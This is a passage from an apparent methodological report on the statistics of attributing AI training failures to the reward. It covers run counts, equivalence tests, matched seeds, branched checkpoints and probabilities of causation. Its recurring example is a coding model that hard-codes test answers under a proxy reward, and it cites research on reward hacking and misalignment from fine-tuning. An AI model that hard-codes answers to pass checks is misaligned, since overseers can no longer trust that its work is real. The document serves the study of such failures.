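Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. A researcher would need about 1,530 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens in one run out of 512, like the oddest of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents. With 512 runs, the chance is 63%. Training a large language model 1,530 times for one experiment is impractical, so a comparison of rewards can't rule out failures this rare.

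### Showing that the reward makes no difference

If both arms hard-code at similar rates, a developer cannot rule out the reward as a cause by reporting that there was no significant difference, because the experiment may have had no chance of detecting one.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, turn the test around. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then has to reject both the claim that the true difference is δ or more and the claim that it is −δ or less. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. If the two arms really are identical, the number of runs per arm for 80% power is

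n = 2 (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 17.1 × σ² / δ²

For the coding model, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a margin of 10, that is about 70 runs per arm.

Knopov and Shvai developed the method after one of them had compared two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar images. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. With two runs per method, the averages differed by less than 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai calculate that, with that much variation between runs, two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. The test would need twelve runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were as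 large as the one they observed.

An experiment can fail to show either that the reward made a difference or that it didn't. With two or three runs per arm, this is the most likely result unless the effect is very large. A developer who retrains with the intended reward and sees the failure persist may therefore be unable to conclude that the original reward had no influence on it.

### Estimating the variation from a pilot

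Every formula above needs the standard deviation between runs, which the developer doesn't know in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, suggests estimating it with a pilot of about ten seeds, then choosing the smallest improvement that would matter. Colas and colleagues' 2018 worked example instead takes the improvement from its pilot. It compares two variants of an algorithm with five runs each, finds a gap of 1,382 points with p = 0.10, and plans the main experiment to detect a gap of that size. But a gap measured in five runs is very noisy, and if the pilot exaggerated it, the main experiment will have too few runs.

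In their case, the power calculation gave ten runs per variant, which was enough to reach p = 0.0037. The calculation assumed a one-sided test, however, and a two-sided test would have needed 13 runs.

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is also noisy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy from three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the true value were 4.4, detecting the study's largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Detecting the largest effect would take only three runs per arm if the true value were 2.3, but about 400 if it were 27.7.

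Small pilots also tend to underestimate the variation, which makes the main experiment too small. Colas and colleagues show that if the true standard deviation is 1, a five-run pilot can easily produce an estimate of 0.6. A researcher who wanted to detect a difference of 0.9 with a one-sided test would then plan 7 runs per arm when 17 were needed, and would detect the effect slightly less than half the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation asks for.

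Knopov and Shvai tested the whole procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs for each of two imaginary methods, used the formula to plan an equivalence test, and then drew fresh runs. All the runs came from the same collection, so the methods were identical and the test should have established equivalence 80% of the time. It did so only 60% to 66% of the time, depending on the margin, because two thirds of the pilots had led to plans with too few runs. This happened partly because a variance estimated from few runs falls below the true value more often than above it, and partly because a minority of seeds gave much worse models. Ten pilot runs contain none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time. A developer looking for cheating that appears under only a few seeds would have the same problem.

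They propose replacing the pilot's estimate of the variance with an upper confidence bound. With five pilot runs in each arm and an 80% bound, this raises the planned number of runs by about 74%. In their experiments, it brought the power close to the target. The correction adds many runs, but fewer than would be wasted on an experiment that has to be thrown away.

Variation measured on one test may also not carry over to another, as happened with McCoy and colleagues' models. Knopov and Shvai compared 25 of Sellam and colleagues' BERT copies, all trained with the same recipe, on three language tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 points on one task and 6.1 on another. To show that two methods were equivalent to within one point, a researcher would need 636 runs per method on the second task. On the first, the formula gives three runs, which Knopov and Shvai round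 up to five because it is unreliable below that.

### Adding runs in stages

A developer who can't predict the variation might prefer to train a few models and then train more if the results are unclear. Doing this informally raises the false positive rate. Suppose the reward has no effect and the developer tests at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per arm, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is about 14%, because each extra test is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance.

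The solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. With three looks, the Bonferroni correction from the previous section would require p < 1.67% at each. That is stricter than necessary, because the later looks include the earlier runs, so their results are correlated. A threshold of about 2.2% at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. These are called group sequential designs, and medical trials have used them for decades.

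*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning. In the paper's main illustration, the researcher trains each algorithm five times and computes the difference between the scores. A permutation test then shuffles the runs between the algorithms many times to see how often a difference that large would arise if the scores didn't depend on the algorithm. If the result is clear, the experiment stops. Otherwise the researcher adds another five runs per algorithm and tests all the data again, up to a maximum set at the start. The thresholds account for repeated testing and for comparing more than two algorithms at once.

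In one experiment, Mathieu and colleagues allowed at most 30 runs per algorithm. On HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to conclude that SAC was better than another algorithm, PPO. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ten runs each were enough to distinguish SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 did not distinguish it from PPO. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper. By Knopov and Shvai's reasoning, that is too strong, because reaching the maximum number of runs without a significant difference doesn't show that the algorithms perform equally.

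The method has other limits, which Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge. With small samples, it guarantees a low error rate only when testing whether the two distributions of scores differ at all, not whether their averages differ. If two arms had the same average hard-coding rate but one had more extreme runs, the test might still report a difference. As with all early stopping, the estimated effect also tends to be too large, because an experiment that stops as soon as the result looks convincing tends to stop when chance has made the effect look large.

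Still, testing in stages suits retraining comparisons well. If the proxy reward leads to cheating in nearly every run and the intended reward never does, the developer will find out after about five runs per arm. Only a smaller or less regular effect uses up the rest of the budget. Knopov and Shvai's two-stage design is simpler. It uses the pilot only for planning and leaves those runs out of the final test, so the developer has to do extra runs but does not have to adjust any thresholds.

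### How many runs published studies use

Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs in every deep reinforcement learning paper at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 papers that used the Mujoco benchmarks, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

Recent studies of misalignment and reward hacking are similar. In one typical study, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models on advice that is sound in its own setting, such as telling researchers to keep their raw data. The models then gave the same advice where it does harm, such as telling an app developer to keep users' private data. They ran each experiment with three seeds and reported the average. Wang and colleagues also used three seeds.

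The next table gives examples of experiments from 2025 and 2026, with the smallest effect that an ordinary t-test would detect 80% of the time if each arm had the number of runs shown. Deng and colleagues ran each set-up ten times to predict when cheating starts, not to compare rewards.

| Study | Runs per condition | Detectable effect, in standard deviations | Detectable effect if σ is 20 points |
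|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein; Golechha and colleagues | 2 | 5.7 | more than 100 points |
| *Steering RL Training*; Wang and colleagues; Bakman and colleagues | 3 | 3.1 | 61 points |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | 5 | 2.0 | 40 points |
| Deng and colleagues | 10 | 1.3 | 26 points |

With two runs per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, no possible difference between two percentages could be detected reliably.

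Three runs can be enough when the effect is very large compared with the spread between runs, as is probably true of Bakman and colleagues' strongest results. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose by 28 to 48 points, depending on the model. The model before fine-tuning has no seed to vary, so the comparison is between three runs and one known value. Such a comparison can reliably detect an effect of about 3.3 standard deviations, so it would detect a 28-point rise if the standard deviation between runs were below about 8 points. On questions about physical safety, the share rose by only about 6 points for two of the models. Three runs would reliably detect that only if the standard deviation were below 2 points.

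The same study tested four models in three subject areas, and misalignment rose in all 12 combinations. If misalignment had been equally likely to rise or fall in each, it would rise in all 12 about one time in 4,000. The combinations aren't fully independent, because the four models shared the same three training sets, but the agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in any one model.

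Wang and colleagues also relied on repetition across subjects when they found that models trained on subtly wrong advice were on average slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice. Three seeds in one subject could hardly establish such a slight difference, but the study compared the two kinds of advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, which gives 24 runs on each side. More runs would not settle what caused the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent and not as misaligned.

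Cost largely explains why studies use so few seeds, and it matters most in pretraining. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes repeated seeds as uncommon in comparisons at this scale, and cites two recent examples that used one run per method for models of one to eight billion parameters. Its own main comparisons used three seeds for models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. In one configuration, training broke down with one of the three seeds. A study with a single run would have either missed this failure or mistaken it for the normal result.

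The number of seeds also tends to fall as models grow. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds in its controlled experiments for models of up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three for models of 163 and 431 million. The experiments therefore gave the least information about how much results vary by chance for the largest models, whose runs took the most compute.

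## Can matched seeds or shared checkpoints reduce the number of runs?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the runs in one arm are independent of the runs in the other. A developer can instead use the same seeds in both arms, a method called matched seeds or, in older work on simulation, common random numbers. If seed 7 tends to produce a model that hard-codes a lot whichever reward it receives, subtracting the seed 7 result in one arm from the seed 7 result in the other removes the part of the noise that comes from the seed.

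### What matching can save

Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the hard-coding rate in the two arms, and let ρ be the correlation, across seeds, between the rates of the two models that share a seed. The difference between two such models has variance

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

If both arms vary equally, the average difference over n matched seeds has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0, this is the formula for independent arms. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth, and a negative correlation increases it. In the first section's invented table of four seeds, seed 2 was the best under the proxy reward and the worst under the intended one. The correlation in that table is −0.99, so matching would nearly double the variance. Sellam and colleagues see little reason to expect negative correlations in practice.

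The same formula appears in *FlowCred* (2026), which trains a text-to-video system partly by comparing prompts on the same seeds. The seed only has to influence one video there, whereas in a retraining comparison its influence has to last through thousands of weight updates.

Runs that share a seed can stay correlated, at least in one simulator. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used a simulated economy in which a government agent learns to set taxes for 100 households. For each of three rewards, he trained the agent with and without the power to pay a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. He then measured the correlation between matched runs on output per person and on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality.

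| The government's reward | Correlation for output | Correlation for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Output and equality | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Equality | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Under the mixed reward, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma used the matching and −0.097 to +0.018 when he treated the same 44 runs as independent, so only the matched interval excluded zero.

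Sharma's explanation is that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. In support, he found that the difference in output between two runs with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the difference between runs with different seeds. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50–70%.

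Changing the reward might also change the regime. Sharma trained under three rewards, but he reports correlations only between runs with and without basic income under the same reward, so they don't show how well a shared seed matches runs whose rewards differ. He also tested only one simulator and warns that matching helps less when much of the randomness is outside the seed's control.

### What a matched analysis costs

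A significance test on a few matched pairs loses some power when the correlation between paired runs is zero. Sharma writes that matching loses no efficiency in this case, but that is true only of the variance. A paired t-test on n pairs has n − 1 degrees of freedom to estimate the spread of the differences, while an unpaired test on the same runs has 2n − 2. With three seeds, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate for the paired test and 2.8 for the unpaired test. The correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before the paired interval is usually narrower. The break-even point is about 0.3 with five seeds and a little over 0.1 with ten.

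A developer can match the seeds and still analyse the runs with an unpaired test, as if they were independent. If the correlation between matched runs is positive, this test is slightly too cautious, so it doesn't produce extra false positives. The developer has to choose the analysis before seeing the results, because running both tests and reporting the better one raises the false positive rate.

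Matched pairs also allow a sign test, which only counts how many pairs favour each arm. If the reward has no effect, each pair is equally likely to favour either arm, so the chance that all n pairs agree, in either direction, is 2/2ⁿ. This is 6.25% for five pairs and 3.1% for six, so a two-sided result below 5% needs at least six pairs, and with exactly six they must all agree. Even if the proxy reward makes things worse in 90% of pairs, all six will agree in that direction only 53% of the time. The test ignores the size of the differences, which wastes information when they are consistent but limits the effect of one extreme run.

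### Why a shared seed may match nothing

Two training runs with the same seed tend to diverge if there is even a tiny difference between them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, but in one run they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the two models' accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%. After three passes they were 41.27% and 30.85%. Both reached about 90% by the end, but when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with other tiny changes, the final models varied roughly as much as models trained with different seeds.

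This bears directly on ρ. Suppose that two matched runs drift apart as if by chance. Then the correlation between them is the share of the variance that the seed explains:

ρ = 1 − (variance among runs that share a seed) / (variance among all runs)

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models that differed only in rounding errors from a low-level software library, and 100 in which everything varied. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 points in the first group and 0.26 in the second, which gives ρ ≈ 0.3. The same calculation on test loss gives a value below zero. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% of test images when only the rounding differed and on 10.7% when everything did. So runs that shared a seed were little or no more alike than runs that didn't, at least for accuracy on ordinary images.

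The randomness in that library has no seed. The developer can only switch it off, which slowed the researchers' training by about 15%. Switching it off makes two runs with the same setup produce the same result, but the two arms of a retraining comparison have different rewards.

In the coding example, the two runs would start out identical if the developer removed every other source of randomness. They would write the same programs for the same tasks and receive the same rewards until one program earned a different reward under the two rules. If the model hard-codes one attempt in a thousand and makes 256 attempts per step, the first difference in reward takes four or five steps on average to appear, and fewer if honest programs sometimes pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. From that update on, the weights differ by far more than one rounding error. The same random numbers then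 select different words, so the programs differ and the runs diverge.

Reinforcement learning may preserve more of the seed's effect than this suggests if the seed also fixes something that lasts through training, such as which levels the maze agents trained on. But Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments are evidence against counting on this, because repeating the pretraining seed recovered only a small part of the similarity between models, even though nothing else about the training had changed.

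Matching seeds takes no extra compute, so a developer may as well do it. Using it to justify fewer runs is riskier, because the correlation between matched runs, ρ, is hard to estimate from a pilot. With ten matched pairs and a true correlation of zero, the measured correlation will be 0.3 or higher about one time in five, and a developer who relied on it would run at least 30% fewer seeds than necessary.

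### Branched runs

Two runs can share their early training as well as a seed. In branched runs, the developer trains one model up to some point, saves a checkpoint and starts several runs from it, with different rewards or different seeds. The developer does the shared training only once.

How much the branches have in common depends on when they split. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) partly trained image classifiers, copied them and finished training the copies with different data orders and random alterations of the images. They measured the barrier described earlier, which is how much the error rises along a straight line between the two finished models, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

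| Network | Data | Share of training before the copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except the tiny LeNet, copies that split at the very start of training ended up so far apart that the error along the straight line between their final weights rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that split later ended up closer together, and not merely because they had less training left. For two of the networks, the result was the same when the copies got a full-length training run after the split.

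Two models can stay connected and still behave differently. Summers and Dinneen ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, holding all randomness fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. By Frankle and colleagues' measure, a network like this should already have settled into one basin by then, but the accuracy of the final models varied nearly as much as if the randomness had begun at the start. This variation fell only gradually as they moved the split later. A shared basin may still matter for the kind of failure that interests the developer, since Juneja and colleagues found that models using the word-matching shortcut and models avoiding it lay in different basins. If that holds more widely, branches from a late checkpoint would tend to share a strategy even though their scores vary.

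Frankle and colleagues changed only the noise between copies, not the training objective, so their split points don't show when a change of reward stops mattering. Branching late can also change the question from whether a reward prevents a behaviour to whether it removes one. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint halfway through training with the proxy reward, when the model already hard-codes, and continues one branch with the intended reward. If the hard-coding persists, the intended reward didn't remove it in the remaining time, but it might have prevented it from the start. To test for prevention, the branches have to split before the proxy reward has had any effect, which in practice usually means at the pretrained model.

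Sellam and colleagues saved computation by reusing 25 pretrained copies of BERT to test whether extra training on text with swapped pronouns reduced gender bias. Pretraining each copy took two million steps and about 1,730 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips, while the extra training took another 50,000 steps per copy, one fortieth as many. They could also compare each copy before and after the extra training, and found that most copies improved even though the ranges before and after overlapped. To test training on swapped text from the beginning, they had to pretrain 25 new models, which they had no natural way of pairing with the old ones.

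Sellam and colleagues compared each treated copy with the same copy before the extra steps, so the measured effect includes whatever 50,000 more steps of any training would have done. A retraining comparison can easily avoid this weakness by branching both arms from the same checkpoint and training them for equally long, one with each reward.

### How much of the variation comes from the checkpoint?

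D'Amour and colleagues collected data that help answer this question by fine-tuning each of their five pretrained copies of BERT 20 times. Besides running the shortcut test described earlier, they measured how far the models relied on gender stereotypes in two tasks. In the first, a model scored how similar two sentences were. They checked whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", repeated this for other professions, and correlated the gaps in similarity scores with the real share of women in each job. In the second, a model identified whom a pronoun referred to.

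The 100 models were about equally good at each task, but their correlation with the job statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 on pronouns. To see how much of this spread came from the starting checkpoint, D'Amour and colleagues calculated an F statistic, which compares the variation between the five checkpoint groups with the variation within them. If the checkpoint had no effect, F would be about 1. It was 9.66 for sentence similarity and 7.91 for pronouns.

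F grows with the number of runs per group, so it has to be converted before it says anything about size. With 20 runs per checkpoint,

F ≈ 1 + 20 × (variance between checkpoints) / (fine-tuning variance)

This puts the variance between checkpoints at 0.43 times the fine-tuning variance for sentence similarity and 0.35 times for pronouns. The checkpoint therefore explains about 30% of the total variance for sentence similarity and 26% for pronouns. These shares are rough because five checkpoints give little information about how checkpoints vary. A standard 95% interval for the 30% runs from about 10% to 80%. D'Amour and colleagues also doubt that their data meet the assumptions of the F-test, and they report p-values only to give a sense of scale.

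If a change of reward shifted every checkpoint's behaviour by the same amount, starting both arms from the same checkpoints would cancel out the differences between checkpoints. On these figures, the correlation between arms would be about 0.3, and a comparison that needed 16 runs per arm would need 11. Most of the noise would remain, because it arises during fine-tuning.

### The variance of a branched comparison

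The effect of a reward may depend on the checkpoint. One pretrained model might already be able to hard-code tests, so that the proxy reward easily brings out this behaviour, while another rarely hard-codes them. Let τ² be the variance of the reward's effect between checkpoints. D'Amour and colleagues' study can't provide an estimate of τ², because it measured how the level of bias differs between checkpoints and didn't compare treatments.

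Suppose the developer has K checkpoints and makes L runs per arm from each. For one checkpoint, the difference between the two arms' averages has three parts: the true average effect, this checkpoint's deviation from it, and the chance variation in fine-tuning. The deviation has variance τ². If σ_F² is the variance between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, each arm's average has a variance of σ_F²/L, and the difference between two such averages has twice that. Averaging over K independent checkpoints divides everything by K:

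variance of the estimated effect = τ²/K + 2σ_F²/(KL)

L appears only in the last part, so increasing it does not change τ²/K. The table shows this for an invented case in which the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between checkpoints and the hard-coding rate has a standard deviation of 15 points between fine-tuning runs.

| Checkpoints (K) | Runs per arm from each (L) | Total runs per arm | 95% interval |
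|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ±46 points |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±20 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | ±13 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±10 points |

The intervals assume that the developer knows both variances. With one checkpoint, the developer can't estimate τ, just as a trial with one hospital per treatment can't show how much hospitals vary. An analysis that used only the 20 fine-tuning runs in the second row would give an interval of about ±9 points.

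The same thing happens whenever a set of runs shares an arbitrary choice. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied runs that share their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers tune before the main training. If runs with a shared choice have variance V and a correlation of ρ, the average of k of them has variance

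V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this approaches ρV instead of zero, so any number of such runs gives at most the precision of 1/ρ independent ones. On five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared 100 runs that each had their own hyperparameter search with 100 that shared one search. The first set took 1,070 hours of computing and the second took 21. When the runs that shared a search differed only in their initial weights, which is how researchers usually repeat an experiment, all 100 gave about the precision of two fully independent runs on the most favourable task. When everything except the hyperparameters varied, they gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. This is a reason to vary the data order, the sampling and the choice of training tasks between branched runs, and not only the starting values of a few new weights.

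If the developer has to create the checkpoints, there is a best way to divide the budget. Let C be the cost of making one checkpoint and B the cost of one branch. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

L = (σ_F/τ) × √(C/B)

L is between 9 and 10, given the standard deviations in the table and Sellam and colleagues' ratio of 40 between a full pretraining run and a short continuation. If the checkpoints already exist, as the 25 BERT copies now do, the developer should use as many as possible and run one branch per arm from each.

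None of this matters if the developer will only ever build on one pretrained model. The goal is then to estimate the reward's effect on that model, so τ doesn't enter the calculation and many branches from a single checkpoint are the right design. The conclusion doesn't extend to the next pretrained model. If all the branches train against a single reward model, it also doesn't extend to other possible versions of that reward model, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds reward different answers.

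### When full training can run only once

For the largest models, even a second full training run may be too expensive. The remaining options replace some of the missing runs with assumptions, some of which are easier for the developer to check than others.

Repeating only the last training stage is the natural choice for language models, because the reward usually enters only there. This assumes that the effect would be similar on another pretrained model, or that the study doesn't need to establish whether it would be. Earlier stages can contribute more of the variation due to chance than the last stage does. By Chang and colleagues' rough estimates for average jailbreak rates, repeating only the safety training would have captured little more than a third of that variation.

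A developer can also train many small models in place of one large one, assuming that both the effect of the reward and its spread carry over to the larger size. The spread may not carry over, since LeNet, the smallest network in Frankle and colleagues' study, was also the only one that was stable from the start. The effect can also differ between models. Only two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight language models learned to cheat under the same proxy reward. Training at three or four sizes partly tests the assumption. If the effect is similar at every size or changes steadily, there is some basis for extrapolating, but if it appears at one size and vanishes at the next, the small models can't stand in for the large one.

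Simplifying the environment saves much more compute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, mostly because agents in the smaller mazes needed far fewer attempts to learn. Their first 100 agents took 67 GPU hours instead of 4,000. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. This approach assumes that the simple version preserves whatever causes the failure. They checked this on only one agent, which is a weak check, although it chose as the original agents had. The details of the simplification also mattered, because replacing the textured backgrounds with black ones changed how the agents responded to red and green lines. The researchers still expect agents in richer visual environments to show real preferences between colour and shape, even though colour channels explained most of that behaviour in their maze. A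 simple environment is therefore better for finding out how chance operates than for estimating how often a failure occurs in the system that matters.

The last option is to train one run per arm and estimate the variance from earlier runs. Bouthillier and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of a benchmark score from their own repeated runs, then used it to identify which published improvements were larger than chance would explain. The variation was about as large as the typical improvement. If the standard deviation σ is known exactly, the gap between two single runs has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, to be significant at the 5% level. If σ is estimated from a few earlier runs, the gap has to be larger.

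| Earlier runs used to estimate σ | Gap needed, in estimated standard deviations | Gap needed if the estimate is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 20 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 16 points |
| 20 | 3.0 | 15 points |

Borrowing the spread from earlier runs assumes that those runs measured the same behaviour, that results follow a bell curve, and that the new reward doesn't change the spread. Rewards that allow cheating are likely to violate the last two assumptions. The method has low power even when all three hold. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, declaring one algorithm better whenever a single run won by about two standard deviations gave a false positive in about 10% of cases where the algorithms were equal, and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter.

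A developer who has trained with the proxy reward many times before can compare a new run with the earlier ones by rank, without assuming that results follow a bell curve. If the reward has no effect, a new run with the intended reward is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of old and new runs, so the chance that it hard-codes less than all m earlier runs is 1/(m + 1). With ten earlier runs, that is 9%. Reaching 5% takes 19 earlier runs, or 39 if the developer would also have reported a result in the other direction. The earlier runs must also have used the same starting model, tasks and training length, and few developers keep 39 such runs.

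## When can a failure be blamed on the reward?

Suppose the developer of the coding model could train thousands of models in each arm. Sampling error would almost disappear, and the developer would know the run failure rate under the proxy reward (p₁) and under the intended reward (p₀). The developer could then tell how much the choice of reward matters on average, but not always why a particular model failed.

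### Four patterns

| Failure rate, proxy reward (p₁) | Failure rate, intended reward (p₀) | What the rates support |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | The proxy reward produces the failure |
| 95% | 95% | Something that both arms share produces the failure |
| 50% | 50% | Chance decides, and the reward doesn't change the odds |
| 60% | 20% | The reward and chance both matter |

With rates of 95% and 2%, the developer can blame the proxy reward. This conclusion covers one starting model and one set of tasks, and Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest it may not carry over to others. The rates also don't show how the proxy reward produced the failure. It may have scored hard-coding above honest attempts, or scored them equally while something else in training favoured hard-coding. The developer can check by comparing the scores that hard-coded and honest programs earned on the same tasks.

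If the failure rate is 95% in both arms, replacing the proxy reward won't help, and the developer should look for a cause that both arms share, such as the training tasks or the starting model. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed although its reward was right throughout. It earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protect against monsters but earn nothing. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on longer episodes removed the failure without any change to the reward, and agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

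Equally high rates of hard-coding in both arms don't completely rule out the proxy reward as a cause. If the starting model already hard-codes nearly every answer, both arms may stay near 95% because neither reward trains the habit away. The proxy reward might still teach hard-coding to a model without the habit, and a second comparison starting from such a model would show whether it does.

A comparison of this kind could also help explain why InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, a failure that Shah and colleagues couldn't trace to either cause. OpenAI's raters could rank the same answers again, this time putting harmlessness above helpfulness, and the developers could retrain the model on the new rankings. If the raters had rarely seen harmful questions, few rankings would change and the failure would probably persist. If they had seen many and preferred the harmful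 answers, the failure should shrink.

If half the runs fail under each reward, chance decides whether a run fails, but the rewards may still differ in other ways. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models, and ask how changing the training data alters that distribution. In a small synthetic task, removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions much more spread out. Similarly, a new reward could leave half the runs above the 20% failure threshold but make the failing models hard-code far more than those under the old reward.

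### Why the answer can be a matter of degree

At 60% and 20%, switching to the intended reward prevents many failures but not all, so the question of whether the reward or the learned goal is to blame has no either-or answer. *Outer vs inner misalignment* makes a similar point about individual models. It argues that the training rewards and the model's inductive biases both contribute to every action, and that a misaligned goal is an "outer" failure to the extent that different rewards could have prevented it.

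One measure of that extent is the share of failures that the intended reward would avoid:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (60 − 20) / 60 = 67%

Shares calculated in this way don't have to add up to 100%, so the remaining 33% can't simply be assigned to the way the model generalizes. Suppose the developer keeps the proxy reward but trains on more varied tasks, and the failure rate falls from 60% to 15%. More varied tasks would then prevent 75% of the failures and the intended reward 67%, which adds up to 142%. The total is above 100% because many of the failures happen only with both the flawed reward and the narrow tasks, so changing either one prevents them.

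According to the post, a failure is clearly "outer" if correcting a few training examples would have had a large effect on it, and clearly "inner" if strong inductive biases would have made it very hard to prevent by changing the rewards. A developer could measure this by using the intended reward on 1%, 10% and then all of the training tasks. If correcting 1% of the tasks brings the failure rate down from 60% to 20%, the proxy reward caused most of the failures through a few tasks, and correcting them takes little work. If the rate stays near 60% until nearly every task uses the intended reward, something else in training strongly favours the failure.

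### Did the reward cause this model's failure?

A developer choosing a reward for the next model needs only p₁ and p₀. Why the released model failed is a different question. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates the difference with Ann, who is deciding whether to take an aspirin. In a study, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, so she has good reason to take it. After she takes it and recovers, it is still uncertain whether she would have recovered without it. The study can't show that directly, because nobody in it both took the aspirin and went without.

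In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) define the probability of necessity. For the coding model, this is the chance that a model which failed after training with the proxy reward would have succeeded with the intended reward. It depends on how many seeds fail under both rewards, which can't be worked out from the failure rates alone. The table shows two ways that 100 seeds could produce failure rates of 90% and 50%.

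| What happens with the seed | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with either reward | 40 | 50 |
| Fails only with the proxy reward | 50 | 40 |
| Fails only with the intended reward | 10 | 0 |
| Succeeds with either reward | 0 | 10 |

The proxy reward was necessary for the failure only in seeds that fail with the proxy reward and succeed with the intended one. These make up 50 of the 90 proxy failures if the overlap is as small as possible and 40 of the 90 if it is as large as possible, so the probability of necessity is between 44% and 56%. Training more models can't narrow this range, because both mixtures produce exactly the same failure rates. In general, when p₁ is at least as high as p₀,

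(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

| p₁ | p₀ | Probability that the proxy reward was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 98% to 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| 60% | 20% | 67% to 100% |

If 95% of models fail under the proxy reward and 2% fail under the intended reward, the proxy reward caused nearly every failure in its arm. If 95% fail under both, it caused almost none. If 50% fail under both, we can't tell from the rates whether the proxy reward caused any particular model's failure. It might have made no difference to any seed, or it might have caused every failure in its arm while preventing an equal number that the intended reward would have caused.

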